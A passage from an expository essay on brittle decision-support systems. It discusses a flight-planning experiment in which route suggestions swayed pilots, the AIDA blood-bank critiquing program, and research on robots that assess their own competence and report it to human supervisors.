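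Nothing on either screen distinguished this suggestion from the good ones on the Portland and Oakland flights. The planner had found a route, so it did not display the message for an impossible request. The notification window showed no fuel warning because the route did not call for one. The log showed no turbulence on the eastern route because the planner had searched for a route without any. These checks all used the same forecast as the search, so none of them could reveal that the forecast might be wrong. The map showed the storms on both sides of the route, but the pilot had to recognize the danger himself.

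The display even favoured the poor eastern route. Several pilots in the automatic group also worked out a western route, by sketching or by changing the limits. They rejected it when they saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. Having no other candidate, they went back to the eastern route. A pilot who got suggestions on request found the same kind of turbulence on his western route, but he raised the altitude of the affected leg to avoid it and flew west.

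Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith and McCoy report that in the debriefing these pilots judged it a very poor choice. They knew enough to reject the suggestion but did not use that knowledge while deciding. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong. One pilot, discussing a forecast during the experiment, said that pilots ask themselves where it came from and "how reliable is it?"

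The four had not accepted the suggestion blindly either. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storms in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched routes and three of the ten who could ask for suggestions. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation, because it implies that the pilots did not look for alternatives. Seeing a suggestion before forming their own view can influence which facts people look at, and it gives them something to fall back on when they find a fault in an alternative.

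### What ten pilots per version can show

The number of pilots who took the poor route rose from 1 to 3 to 4 as the computer's part grew, but with groups this small the pattern could easily be chance. If the automatic suggestion had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 1 of 10 against 4 of 10 would still occur about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). A test for a steady rise across all three groups gives a probability of about 13%. A four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40% would require more than 30 pilots for each version. Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but this comparison alone cannot support the word "caused".

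The figure for suggestions on request, 3 of 10, is also less certain than the others. In December 1991, with 27 pilots tested, Smith and McCoy counted 1 of 7 for sketching, 0 of 9 for suggestions on request and 4 of 10 for automatic suggestions. Adding one pilot could raise the count for suggestions on request from 0 to at most 1, so either the researchers changed how they classified the routes or one of the counts is wrong.

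The other flights provide better evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots do. The differences on the Portland flight (2, 9 and 9 of 10) and the Oakland flight (4, 1 and 0 of 10) are statistically significant, and the remarks of the pilots who sketched on the Portland flight show that they thought about the forecast in a way most of the others did not. The experiment therefore gives good reason to believe that suggestions make pilots more likely to choose the computer's route, but only a rough idea of how often this leads them to choose a bad one.

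The fixed order of the cases may have added to the planner's influence. Pilots in the automatic group had seen two reasonable suggestions before they reached the San Antonio flight. Layton and colleagues did not vary the order, so nobody can tell how many would have taken the eastern route if that flight had come first. The order they chose is probably realistic for a planner in daily use, because its users would see many sound routes before a poor one.

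### The same experiment with dispatchers

Like pilots, airline dispatchers routinely replan flights, but from the ground. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment unchanged with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. They asked when the computer's suggestions influence dispatchers, for better or worse, and how the suggestions change the way dispatchers think about the problem.

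Smith, McCoy and Layton drew on both groups in their 1997 paper on brittleness. They concluded that a program's recommendation, if it comes early in a person's evaluation of a problem, can significantly affect how the person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor recommendation caused by brittleness can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. They argue that how well a person's final decision protects against brittleness depends heavily on the program's earlier role.

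The pilots' results support part of this conclusion better than the rest. Pilots who received a suggestion automatically hardly differed from pilots who had to ask for one (9 and 9 on the Portland flight, 4 and 3 on the San Antonio flight), which suggests that timing alone was not decisive. The large difference was between pilots who had a route-finding program and pilots who did not. One explanation is that pilots who could ask tended to ask early, and having to ask for advice does not ensure that people think first. On the San Antonio flight, one of these pilots looked at the weather briefly and then asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, which gave him the same eastern suggestion that the automatic group saw.

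### What the pilots did without suggestions

Removing the suggestions would have spared some pilots the poor route, but the pilots who only sketched also made mistakes. One of them chose the eastern route on the San Antonio flight without a suggestion. He planned one leg at a time, considering only where to go next, and turned away from the west because the display showed storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado. But he was looking at the forecast. The current weather, which mattered more so early in the flight, showed no storms there. People, too, can mistake a forecast for the actual weather. Like the pilots in the automatic group, he said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly better.

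Another pilot who was sketching went east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. Two others each made six attempts at a route before settling on one, which could matter when a crew has little time.

Suggestions also helped on the easier flights. Between Oakland and Joliet, the winds favoured a detour to the north, although the southern storm looked smaller on the map. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. On the Portland flight, two pilots who sketched left the original route too late and wasted fuel.

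Smith and McCoy had already argued that "keep the person in the loop" is too vague to guide a design, because designers and users both make mistakes. They wanted designers to ask what kinds of situations can arise, how often, and how the person and the program would perform together in each, and then to compare the expected value of the possible designs.

A rough version of that comparison is possible if the observed rates are taken at face value. Treat the Oakland flight as the ordinary case and the San Antonio flight as the brittle one. Removing the automatic suggestion sends an extra 40% of pilots on the slower detour in ordinary cases, and saves 30% of pilots from the poor route in brittle cases. Let $c$ be the cost of the slower detour, $H$ the average cost of taking the poor route, and $r$ the share of reroutings that are brittle. Removing the suggestion is worthwhile when

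$$0.3\,r\,H > 0.4\,(1 - r)\,c.$$

If the poor route costs 100 times as much as the detour on average, the two sides balance when about one rerouting in 76 is brittle. If it costs 1,000 times as much, they balance at about one in 750. The researchers could not have measured the share of reroutings that are brittle, $r$, because they designed the cases themselves, and they did not estimate the cost of the poor route, $H$. To decide, an airline would need records of how often its planner's routes ran close to storms that then moved or grew.

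On the Albuquerque flight, there was a single storm near Dallas, and the northern route around it was three minutes faster than the southern one and used about 2% less fuel. But the storm was moving north-east, and ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route. The researchers saw no objective way to say which group was right, because pilots differ in how they picture the weather and in how much extra time and fuel they will accept for safety. They concluded that a planner should always let people build and compare their own routes, even if it also suggests some.

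### Three proposed repairs

Layton and colleagues proposed ways to keep the computer's search while making pilots think about the forecast, rather than recommending a return to sketching. They also warned about weaknesses in their own proposals.

One proposal is to show the best route of each kind, such as the best detour north of a storm beside the best one south of it. Pilots who have to choose between routes must look at the data that distinguish them, and might then ask which would work better if the forecast were wrong. The researchers warn that, under their own proposal, pilots may fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one that the computer missed, or fail to notice that one of the computer's routes is poor.

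The San Antonio results suggest that this repair would have done little there. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group already had a route on each side of the storms, and four of the ten still chose the eastern one. A display with both routes would still have shown turbulence on the western route and none on the eastern. Both routes would have come from a search that took the forecast as fact, so the best eastern route could well have gone through the gap again. To help, the display would need to show what happens to each route if the storms move. Designers also have to decide what counts as a kind of route. For a solid line of storms, the obvious kinds are north and south of it. The kinds are harder to define when storms are scattered, as they were over Texas, and the pilots who sketched routes for that flight chose widely different ones.

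Another proposal is an alert that tells the pilot when a route may come too close to a developing storm. This would have addressed the San Antonio problem directly, because it shows the pilot the risk that the planner ignored. But designers would have to define "too close" and "developing". An alert based on distance alone would sound whether or not the day's forecast was accurate, and pilots who hear many needless alerts may learn to dismiss them. An alert that accounted for the uncertainty of the day's forecast would do better, but it would need an estimate of forecast error. A designer who had that estimate could give it to the planner, which would then avoid the gap without any alert.

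The alert also covers only dangers the designers already know about. The Ohio State group could propose it because they had chosen the San Antonio flight to expose forecast error. They had no reason to build an alert for an omission they had not noticed, and on the Portland flight they overlooked a consequence of the one they had noticed. Layton and colleagues make the related point that protecting users from their own errors is hard because designers must first predict those errors.

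The program could also withhold a suggestion that runs too close to a developing storm. This makes the planner more conservative and keeps pilots from being drawn to that route. It needs the same threshold as the alert but gives the pilot less information, because an alert at least identifies the problem. If the program shows nothing, the pilot may not know whether it found no route, found a doubtful one or has not finished. He is then in the same position as the pilots who only sketched, in the kind of weather where one of them chose the gap and another used 24% more fuel. The program could show its next-best route instead, but that route comes from the same model with one known fault screened out. Pilots who learn that the program hides doubtful routes may also trust the routes it shows too much.

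The researchers also suggest having a second person review routes, with the crew checking the dispatcher's proposals or the dispatcher checking the crew's. Unlike a check inside the program, this does not depend on the program's forecast being right, because the reviewer may know things the program does not. But if both people start from the same suggestion, it will probably influence both, judging by the experiment. The review would be more useful if the second person looked at the weather before seeing the route.

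Later designers have tried to help pilots without making suggestions. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares a system that gives pilots a recommendation in an emergency with one that helps them evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight. The second system recommends nothing, to avoid biasing them. The pilots who only sketched worked under a simple version of this arrangement, with all the weather data a few clicks away, and three of them never looked at the winds on the Oakland flight. A system of this kind has to draw pilots' attention to the decisive facts, but its designers can only make it do so for facts they expect to be decisive.

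## A blood-bank program that criticises instead of recommending

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who saw a finished route thought less about errors in the forecast, and some pilots who sketched every route themselves overlooked the winds. A critiquing system is a possible compromise, because users work out their own solution and the program comments on it. The same group at Ohio State University built one for hospital blood banks, the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), and its evaluation included a case that the program was not fully competent to handle.

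### Finding an antibody

Red blood cells carry molecules called antigens on their surface. The A and B antigens define the familiar blood groups, but there are many others, such as K, Fya and Jka, and people differ in which ones they have. A person exposed to a foreign antigen through a transfusion or pregnancy may form an antibody against it. If a later transfusion contains the same antigen, the antibody can destroy the donated cells. Roubinet (2000), in *Problem-solving strategies in immunohematology*, considers identifying these antibodies of prime importance for preventing such reactions.

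Once the blood bank has identified a patient's antibody, it looks for donors who lack the matching antigen. The figures in *Transfusion Medicine Case Study* imply that about 27% of white donors and 57% of black donors would suit a patient with an antibody against Jkb.

To identify an antibody, a medical technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells with known antigens and records which cells react. If a cell does not react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies against the antigens on it. The remaining antibodies should explain every reaction. This elimination is harder when a patient has more than one antibody, because the reactions of one can hide another. Test conditions also matter. For example, treating the cells with enzymes abolishes the reactions of anti-Fya, the antibody against Fya. Some antibodies also react weakly, especially with cells that carry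 a single dose of the antigen because the donor inherited it from only one parent.

An invented panel of four cells shows the difficulty. The patient has two antibodies, anti-K and anti-Jka, and the last two columns differ only in how strong the anti-Jka is.

| Test cell | K antigen | Jka antigen | Result if anti-Jka has its usual strength | Result if anti-Jka is very weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
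| 1 | present | absent | reaction | reaction |
| 2 | absent | single dose | no reaction | no reaction |
| 3 | absent | double dose | reaction | no reaction |
| 4 | absent | absent | no reaction | no reaction |

If the anti-Jka is at its usual strength, a hasty technologist might rule it out because cell 2 did not react, but the reaction of cell 3 shows that something besides anti-K is present. If the anti-Jka is very weak, only cell 1 reacts, and the patient seems to have anti-K alone.

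Such cases are hard even for people who have studied the subject. The Ohio State group gave 30 medical technology students, who had finished their coursework on blood groups, a case in which two antibodies together looked like a single different one. Twenty-nine got it wrong.

### How the program follows the technologist's reasoning

An expert system that runs a question-and-answer session learns only what it asks for. AIDA gets its information from marks that users make on the data as they work. Miller, Smith and colleagues (1993), in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*, describe the method as it works in the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, a teaching program that the group developed from AIDA:

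1. The student chooses a test from a menu, and the results appear in a table like the one a laboratory would use.
2. The student marks antibodies on the table as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, using a colour for each.
3. The program compares each mark with what its model of expert reasoning would conclude from the same data. If a mark conflicts with the model, a message appears at once and explains why.
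4. When the student gives a final answer, the program checks the answer as a whole.

People solving a case on paper make similar notes, so making the marks takes them little effort. The marks also show intermediate conclusions, so the program can catch a mistake before the student builds on it.

The program's checks cover several kinds of error:

- *A wrong conclusion.* The student rules out an antibody using a single-dose cell, or rules out anti-Fya using enzyme-treated cells.
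- *A missing conclusion.* The student leaves open an antibody that the data exclude.
- *Too little evidence.* The student does not test whether the patient's own cells lack the antigen, although people rarely form antibodies against antigens they have. Or the student does not meet the "3+/3−" rule, which asks for three cells that carry the antigen and react, and three that lack it and do not. If three of six cells reacted at random, they would be exactly the three with the antigen only once in 20 times.
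- *An inconsistent answer.* The proposed antibodies leave some reaction unexplained.
- *An implausible answer.* The proposed antibody is very rare in patients of this kind, or it would be unlikely to produce the observed results.

The tutor can also show its own interpretation of a test, but it first instructs students to mark as many antibodies as they can themselves. It then points out only those they have not reached the right conclusion about. The flight planner's automatic version worked in the opposite order, showing its answer before the pilot had formed one.

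On the four-cell panel, the checks catch mistakes when the anti-Jka has its usual strength. A technologist who rules it out on cell 2 gets a message about the single dose, and one who overlooks the reaction of cell 3 gets a message about an unexplained reaction. When the antibody is very weak, a double-dose cell is no longer safe for ruling it out. A technologist who rules out anti-Jka on cell 3 has still followed the program's rules, and anti-K explains all four results, so no message appears. A more suspicious technologist who leaves anti-Jka open may even get a message about a missing conclusion.

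A patient with anti-K alone would produce the same four results, so no set of rules could distinguish the two patients using only this panel. The technologist would need other evidence, such as a more sensitive test or a record that an earlier laboratory had found anti-Jka.

### A program that did part of the work

The group first compared different ways of building the same kind of knowledge into a program. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, an older article that went online in 2020, reports on the errors technologists make in identifying antibodies and how alternative designs affect them. A design that did part of the analysis for the user led people into new errors on cases beyond its competence, while a critiquing version did not.

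A likely reason is that partial automation hides evidence from the user. If a program crosses an antibody off the list, the user sees a shorter list and has little reason to reopen the question. The user may then do everything else carefully and correctly and still reach the wrong answer. A technologist who crossed off the antibody by hand would have looked at the cell that justified it, and might remember that its reaction was doubtful.

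### The controlled evaluation

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, then tested the critiquing design on practising medical technologists. One group solved four cases with AIDA's critiques, and a control group solved the same cases without decision support. The group with critiques misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). The researchers later reported that the critiques reduced errors by 30% to 62% on the four cases.

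AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the four cases. The technologists with critiques did better on this case too, but the researchers call the improvement only "a trend", meaning that it could be due to chance. The very small probability above comes from all four cases together, so it is mostly evidence about cases the program could handle.

A single case is a weak test. A study needs about 40 people per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in misdiagnoses from 50% to 20% on one case. The result therefore does not establish that AIDA helps when its knowledge falls short. It is some evidence that the critiques did not do great harm there, as the group's experience with partial automation gave reason to fear.

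On the San Antonio flight, by contrast, pilots with a suggested route tended to do worse than pilots without one. Neither difference is statistically reliable on its own, and the tasks differ in many ways besides the form of the advice. The group's earlier comparison is better evidence that form matters, because its designs dealt with the same task.

### Why criticism might survive a faulty model

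Guerlain and colleagues explain the result by noting that technologists who receive a critique have already worked through the case, which gives them "a basis for judging the computer's reasoning". When the program flags that they ruled out an antibody on a single-dose cell, they can check the criticism in seconds because they have just looked at that cell. The user of a recommendation has to reconstruct its reasoning before judging it, and may have no independent view to compare it with.

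Critiquing a solution also takes less knowledge than recommending one. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, defines a critiquing system as one that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or complete solution. An expert system takes only the description, so it must be able to produce a whole solution. Irandoust recommends critiquing systems for open-ended fields in which nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge.

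Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues at the University of Colorado worked in such a field, design. One of their programs commented on kitchen floor plans, for example when the user placed the stove in front of a window. Such a rule is useful even if the program contains nothing about plumbing and could not lay out a kitchen itself. According to Irandoust, Fischer and colleagues credit criticism with helping knowledge to grow, eliminating errors and promoting mutual understanding. These benefits come from the discussion a critique starts, so even a critique the user rejects can have some of them.

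How much knowledge a critic needs depends on how it evaluates the user's work. Irandoust distinguishes two procedures. In the differential procedure, the program generates its own solution and reports where the user's differs. Such a critic must know enough to solve the problem, and if its solution is wrong, its comments will push the user towards the wrong answer. In the analytical procedure, the program checks the user's solution against separate rules. If a situation makes one rule invalid, the others may still hold.

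AIDA's several kinds of check probably helped in the same way. A weak antibody undermines the rule about double-dose cells but not the rule that people rarely form antibodies against their own antigens. So a technologist who has wrongly settled on another antibody may still get a valid message that the patient's own cells carry the matching antigen. That could explain why people did somewhat better on a case the program could not fully handle.

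### Where criticism can still fail

A critic's checks embody a design model, so the general argument for brittleness applies to them unchanged. When the critic represents two different cases identically, the user may know what distinguishes them, but the critic does not supply that knowledge. Irandoust accordingly writes only that critics can "in principle" answer the problem of cases beyond a system's competence.

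A critiquing program can also flag a correct answer because the case is unusual. The Transfusion Medicine Tutor flags answers that are rare in the population, such as anti-C alone in an Rh-negative patient. Miller and colleagues quote an expert who calls implausible answers "unicorns" and advises anyone who reaches one to check again more closely. The check is reasonable, because practising technologists do reach such answers by mistake.

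Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare antibody, and that technologists always identify it when it is present but also wrongly identify it in ten cases out of 1,000. The check then flags 11 answers in 1,000 cases, ten of them wrong. This is a far better record than that of the hypothetical user who filtered an expert system's advice, but the check also flags every correct diagnosis of the antibody.

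The harm from a mistaken critique depends on how the technologist responds. Running another test uses only some time and some of the patient's serum, but a technologist who abandons a correct answer because of the critique ends up with a wrong diagnosis.

Whether a critic helps on cases beyond its competence therefore depends on two groups of users. Let $q$ be the share of users who would solve such a case correctly without the program. Let $y$ be the share of these who give up their correct answer because of a mistaken critique, and $g$ the share of the others who reach the correct answer because of a valid one. The program changes the proportion of correct answers by

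$$(1-q)\,g - q\,y.$$

If $q$ is 60% and both $g$ and $y$ are 25%, the program rescues ten users in every 100 and misleads 15. If only 10% of the users who were right give in, it misleads six and does more good than harm. With very skilled users, $q$ might be 90%, and then $g$ must be more than nine times as large as $y$ for the program to help. So a critic that helps ordinary technologists on unusual cases could make the best ones perform worse, unless they are also much better at dismissing its mistakes. AIDA's result on the difficult case is an average over the technologists in the study, so it may hide both effects.

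A missing message is harder to interpret than a mistaken one, because it can mean either that the program checked the user's reasoning and found nothing wrong or that it has no rule for the situation. In the four-cell panel, the technologist who misses the weak antibody gets no message because the program has no rule for that situation, and could easily take this as approval. Users who have seen the program catch many errors have more reason to take a missing message as approval, so a good record on ordinary cases may increase the danger on unusual ones. A designer could reduce the ambiguity by having the program list the checks it made and what each one assumes, for example that antibodies are strong enough to react with double-dose cells. A technologist who doubted that assumption could then discount the check.

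A critic also depends on the quality of the solution it receives. When the group tested an early version of its tutor, which gave students complete cases to solve, many students seemed overwhelmed. The researchers concluded that a program that only reacts to errors may not be the most effective way to teach people who make many of them. They added lessons on the separate steps and a paper checklist of the goals and knowledge students were expected to apply.

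They then tested the revised tutor on the 30 students who had done badly on the disguised pair of antibodies. Half worked with the program's critiques, the checklist and an instructor, and the other half saw only a summary after each case. Everyone then solved two more cases with the critiques switched off. On a case matched to the original one, 2 of the 15 fully supported students were wrong, compared with 11 of the other 15. On the last case, 1 fully supported student was wrong, compared with 11 of the others.

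The researchers could not separate the effect of the critiques from that of the checklist and the instructor. But the result bears on Woods's question of how people will keep the skill to judge a program's advice if the program does the diagnosing. These students did the diagnosing themselves throughout training and could still do it without the program's help.

### Making brittle technologies useful

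The researchers continued to treat brittleness as a permanent condition of design. In 2017, Philip Smith, who had worked on both the flight planner and AIDA, joined a panel at the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Rayo, Smith and colleagues, 2017) lists the panel's questions: what researchers know about how a system's design affects people's performance once a situation exceeds the system's competence envelope, what guidance designers have for such situations, and what remains to be studied. The panel also included Emilie Roth, who 30 years earlier had led the study of technicians working with an expert system.

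More than two decades after AIDA's evaluation, the panellists thought research and practice had clearly shown the importance of designing complex systems around people, especially for anomalous situations. They were less satisfied with designers' ability to act on this, and one of their aims was to work out how to turn the research into effective designs.

Smith used the same title for a chapter in *Cognitive systems engineering*, which Smith and Hoffman edited (2018). The chapter examines words such as "compliance" and "overreliance", which researchers often use to explain why people follow a brittle program's bad advice. Smith argues for explaining the outcome by how the task, the surrounding conditions, the tool's design and the user's thinking interact. The chapter describes models of attention, perception, memory and problem solving, and discusses designs that would support each of them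 better.

If the trouble is overreliance, the obvious response is to urge users to be more sceptical, but if it lies in the tool and how it steers attention, designers can change the tool. AIDA's designers changed the order of events so that technologists examined the evidence before they saw the program's comments on it.

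## Robots that check the assumptions behind their plans

When the antibody program had no rule for a weak antibody, it displayed nothing, and the technologist had to judge whether the program's assumptions held. A program could instead test its own assumptions and report the result. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich argue for this in robotics in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*. They call autonomous systems "brittle" and point out that the people supervising these systems often rely on their reports. A program that forecasts whether a robot will succeed is a decision aid, though a robot acting by itself is not, because a supervisor can use the forecast to decide whether to let the robot continue.

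### Assumption-alignment tracking

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) presents a four-step method called *assumption-alignment tracking*.

1. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making programs. Their first robot, a simulated one, had to reach its charger in a maze. One program turned pictures from an overhead camera into a map, another planned a path and a third drove the wheels. The mapping program assumed, for example, that the camera had little noise and that nothing else in the maze was blue like the robot. The driving program assumed that the robot moved straight when it drove forward.
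2. They write a checker for each assumption, which tests it again and again from the robot's own observations. The checker for camera noise, for instance, measures how much the map of obstacles has changed over the last few images.
3. They run the robot many times, often with something deliberately wrong. At each moment they record the checkers' readings and, once the run is over, how much longer the rest of the task took than the planner had predicted.
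4. On a new run, the program finds the past moments whose readings most resemble the current ones, and uses the delays that followed them to forecast the finishing time.

The third step is needed because detecting a violated assumption is not enough to determine how much the violation matters. A noisy camera might delay the robot by three seconds or prevent it from ever arriving.

### From a noisy camera to a new forecast

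The formulas in this example come from *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), but the run and the past moments are invented.

A robot has been driving for 60 seconds and must reach its charger within 220. Its planned path has five straight pieces with a total length of 200 metres, and it drives at 5 metres per second. Under normal conditions the robot needs about 4 seconds to turn onto each piece, and small corrections add 20% to the driving time. The planner therefore predicts that the remaining time will be

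$$C = 4 \times 5 + 1.2 \times \frac{200}{5} = 68 \text{ seconds},$$

so the robot should arrive after 128 seconds, well within the limit.

Now the camera becomes noisy, and the noise checker's reading changes from 0 (assumption holds) to 1 (violated). To keep a single bad reading from swinging the forecast, the program gives the newest reading a weight of 0.7 and the previous smoothed value a weight of 0.3. The smoothed value rises to 0.7, then 0.91, then 0.97. Other checkers react too, because a noisy picture also makes the map inconsistent.

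Each past moment has a multiplier $\eta$, the time the rest of that run took divided by the time the planner had predicted. If the planner predicted 50 more seconds for a past run and it took 150, the multiplier is 3. Applied to the current run, this gives a finishing time of $60 + 68 \times 3 = 264$ seconds. To give more similar moments more influence, each is weighted by 5.5 minus the distance between its readings and the current ones, with a minimum weight of 0.5. The real program used the 15 nearest moments, but this example uses five.

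| Distance from current readings | Weight | Multiplier $\eta$ | Forecast finish (seconds) | Within 220 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 264 | no |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 230 | no |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 196 | yes |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 332 | no |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 162 | yes |

The moments that predict success account for 7 of the 20 units of weight, so the forecast chance of success is 35%. If the planned path has not changed, the planner still predicts 128 seconds.

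### Tests on three robots

Gautam and colleagues ran the simulated robot 41 times in each of four mazes, varying the camera noise, image distortion, wheel drift and speed. The more violations the checkers reported per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The researchers trained the forecaster on two mazes and tested it on the other two. They compared it with a baseline that used only the robot's average speed and distance travelled. The baseline did worse early in the run and caught up later, while a forecaster that used both kinds of information did best overall.

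Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern with two more robots. The first was a simulated robot that planned its moves through a grid using a wrong description of the grid. The researchers trained the forecaster on cases with one error in the description and tested it on cases with two. The second was a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. It did 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera's settings in two thirds of each set. Forecasts for the grid robot took longer to become reliable because it could sense only the squares next to it, whereas the other two robots had a camera over the whole scene.

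The checkers and forecaster needed over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the navigation robot's own programs.

A later paper, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, measured the reliability of the forecasts in two ways. *Discrimination* is how often the program forecasts a higher chance of success for a random successful case than for a random failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the forecast chance of success and the share of cases that succeeded.

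| Program | Discrimination, navigation | Calibration error, navigation | Discrimination, arm | Calibration error, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecaster | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Same, with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Same, with its probabilities rescaled | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second program that judges the forecast | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

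The original forecaster's percentages for the real arm were off by 24 points on average, which would mislead a supervisor who took them literally. Rescaling them against separate runs almost removes the error but barely changes the order of the cases, so it cannot help the program tell successes from failures.

The last row describes a second program that estimates whether the forecast is right. Its inputs are the distance to the nearest past moments, the forecaster's confidence, the share of the predicted total time already used and the share of the task completed. The researchers compare its discrimination directly with the forecaster's, but its figure measures how well it separates right forecasts from wrong ones, while the forecaster's measures how well it separates successes from failures. The last row does show that a supervisor can use the second program fairly reliably to decide when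 to ignore the forecast.

All these figures come from the kinds of fault that the researchers had planned for and included in the training data. They don't measure how well the forecaster would handle a fault nobody had considered.

### Learning from a person where to act alone

A person watching a robot may know about dangers that its designers never listed. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the robot uses this knowledge without anyone having to write it down. It learns from a person's reactions which of four levels of autonomy to use in each situation. In the table, $T(s')$ is the chance that the robot's action leads to state $s'$ according to its model, and $\tau(s')$ is the same chance if the person takes over.

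| Level | The person's part | Chance of reaching state $s'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | does the action | $\tau(s')$ |
| 1 | approves or refuses in advance | $p_{\text{yes}}\,T(s') + p_{\text{no}}\,[s' = s]$ |
| 2 | watches and can take over | $p_{\text{quiet}}\,T(s') + p_{\text{override}}\,\tau(s')$ |
| 3 | none | $T(s')$ |

The term $[s'=s]$ equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise, because a refused robot stays where it is. The robot estimates the four probabilities $p$ from the person's past reactions. Its *competence* for action $a$ in state $s$ is the level with the lowest expected total cost $q$, including the cost of the person's time, if it knew the person's true probabilities:

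$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q\big(s,(a,l)\big).$$

The robot must get permission before it tries a level it has not yet been allowed to use.

In simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and pass through doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At obstacles it began with only autonomy levels 0 and 1. In its first delivery it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th delivery on the same route, after about 275 reactions from the person, it did 87.5% of its actions alone, left the rest to the person and no longer asked for approval. When the start and destination changed every time, it needed about 375 reactions and 450 deliveries to find the best level almost everywhere. The researchers left experiments with real people for later.

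The method works well despite one kind of missing variable. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and cannot tell which kind a door is. A person who correctly approves only the push doors seems to the robot to answer at random. Suppose that half the doors are push doors, that answering takes the person 2 units of effort and that opening a door takes them 10. If the robot asks at every door, the person spends an average of $2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$ units per door, compared with 5 if the robot could tell the doors apart. The missing variable makes more work for the person, but their refusals keep the robot from pushing the wrong doors.

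This protection disappears at level 3, where the robot gets no reactions from the person. If someone replaces a push door with a pull door after the robot has earned full independence in opening it, nobody will refuse its attempt to open the new one. The proof that the robot finds its competence assumes that the person's reactions follow a stable pattern, which requires the robot's abilities to stay fixed. The robot's estimate of its competence also depends on the person's judgment. A person who overrates the robot will approve too much, so the method still faces Woods's question of how well users can filter a machine's bad decisions.

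In a follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let the robot use the pattern of reactions to find features missing from its model and add them. A run of apparently random reactions suggests that a feature is missing. But the robot can add only features that its sensors record, so it would have to detect the handle on a pull door before it could learn what handles mean.

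### Scoring the parts of a planner

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that the assumptions behind a sophisticated agent can be "staggeringly large" in number, so that designers will rarely capture them all. They propose, as a complement to assumption tracking, that a robot analyse its own decision-making process and score how well it fits the task. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, call this approach *factorized machine self-confidence*. It has five factors, each with its own score:

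- whether the robot has interpreted its command correctly;
- whether its model of the world is valid;
- how good its planning method is;
- how favourable the likely outcomes are;
- how well it has done in the past.

The outcome score is the easiest to compute. The robot simulates the task $N$ times and compares each total reward $r_i$ with the lowest acceptable reward $r^*$. It then averages the gains above that line and the losses below it:

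$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(r_i - r^*, 0), \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(r^* - r_i, 0).$$

The score depends on the ratio $U/L$, and $(U-L)/(U+L)$ is one way to put that ratio on a scale from −1 to 1. If 90 of 100 simulations end 10 points above the line and 10 end 20 points below it, then $U = 9$, $L = 2$ and the score is 0.64. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) divides this scale into five labels from "very bad" to "very good", and 0.64 counts as "good".

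In that study, people guided a simulated robot to a goal and could switch between steering it themselves and letting it drive. When they saw the robot's label before starting, their reliance on it matched its abilities better and their performance improved. The label helps only as far as the simulations resemble the real task. If the robot in the example really failed 30% of the time, its score should be 0.08, or "fair", but if its model assumed a 10% failure rate, it would still display "good".

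The model validity score is meant to detect this. It is also the hardest of the five scores to compute, because the robot has to compare its model with a world it knows mostly through that model. When Cao and colleagues reviewed the work in 2023, they listed methods for scoring only two factors, the outcomes and the planning method.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a partial solution. The robot keeps comparing its observations with its model's predictions, and recalculates its outcome score when a statistical test finds that they have diverged. Nobody has to list the model's assumptions, because any error in the model that changes the observations can set off the test, much as a conflicting measurement did in Davis's circuit program. The team tried this on a simulated delivery. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to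 aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a demonstration in which a person used the robot's self-assessments to decide how much independence to give it.

### Assumptions nobody listed

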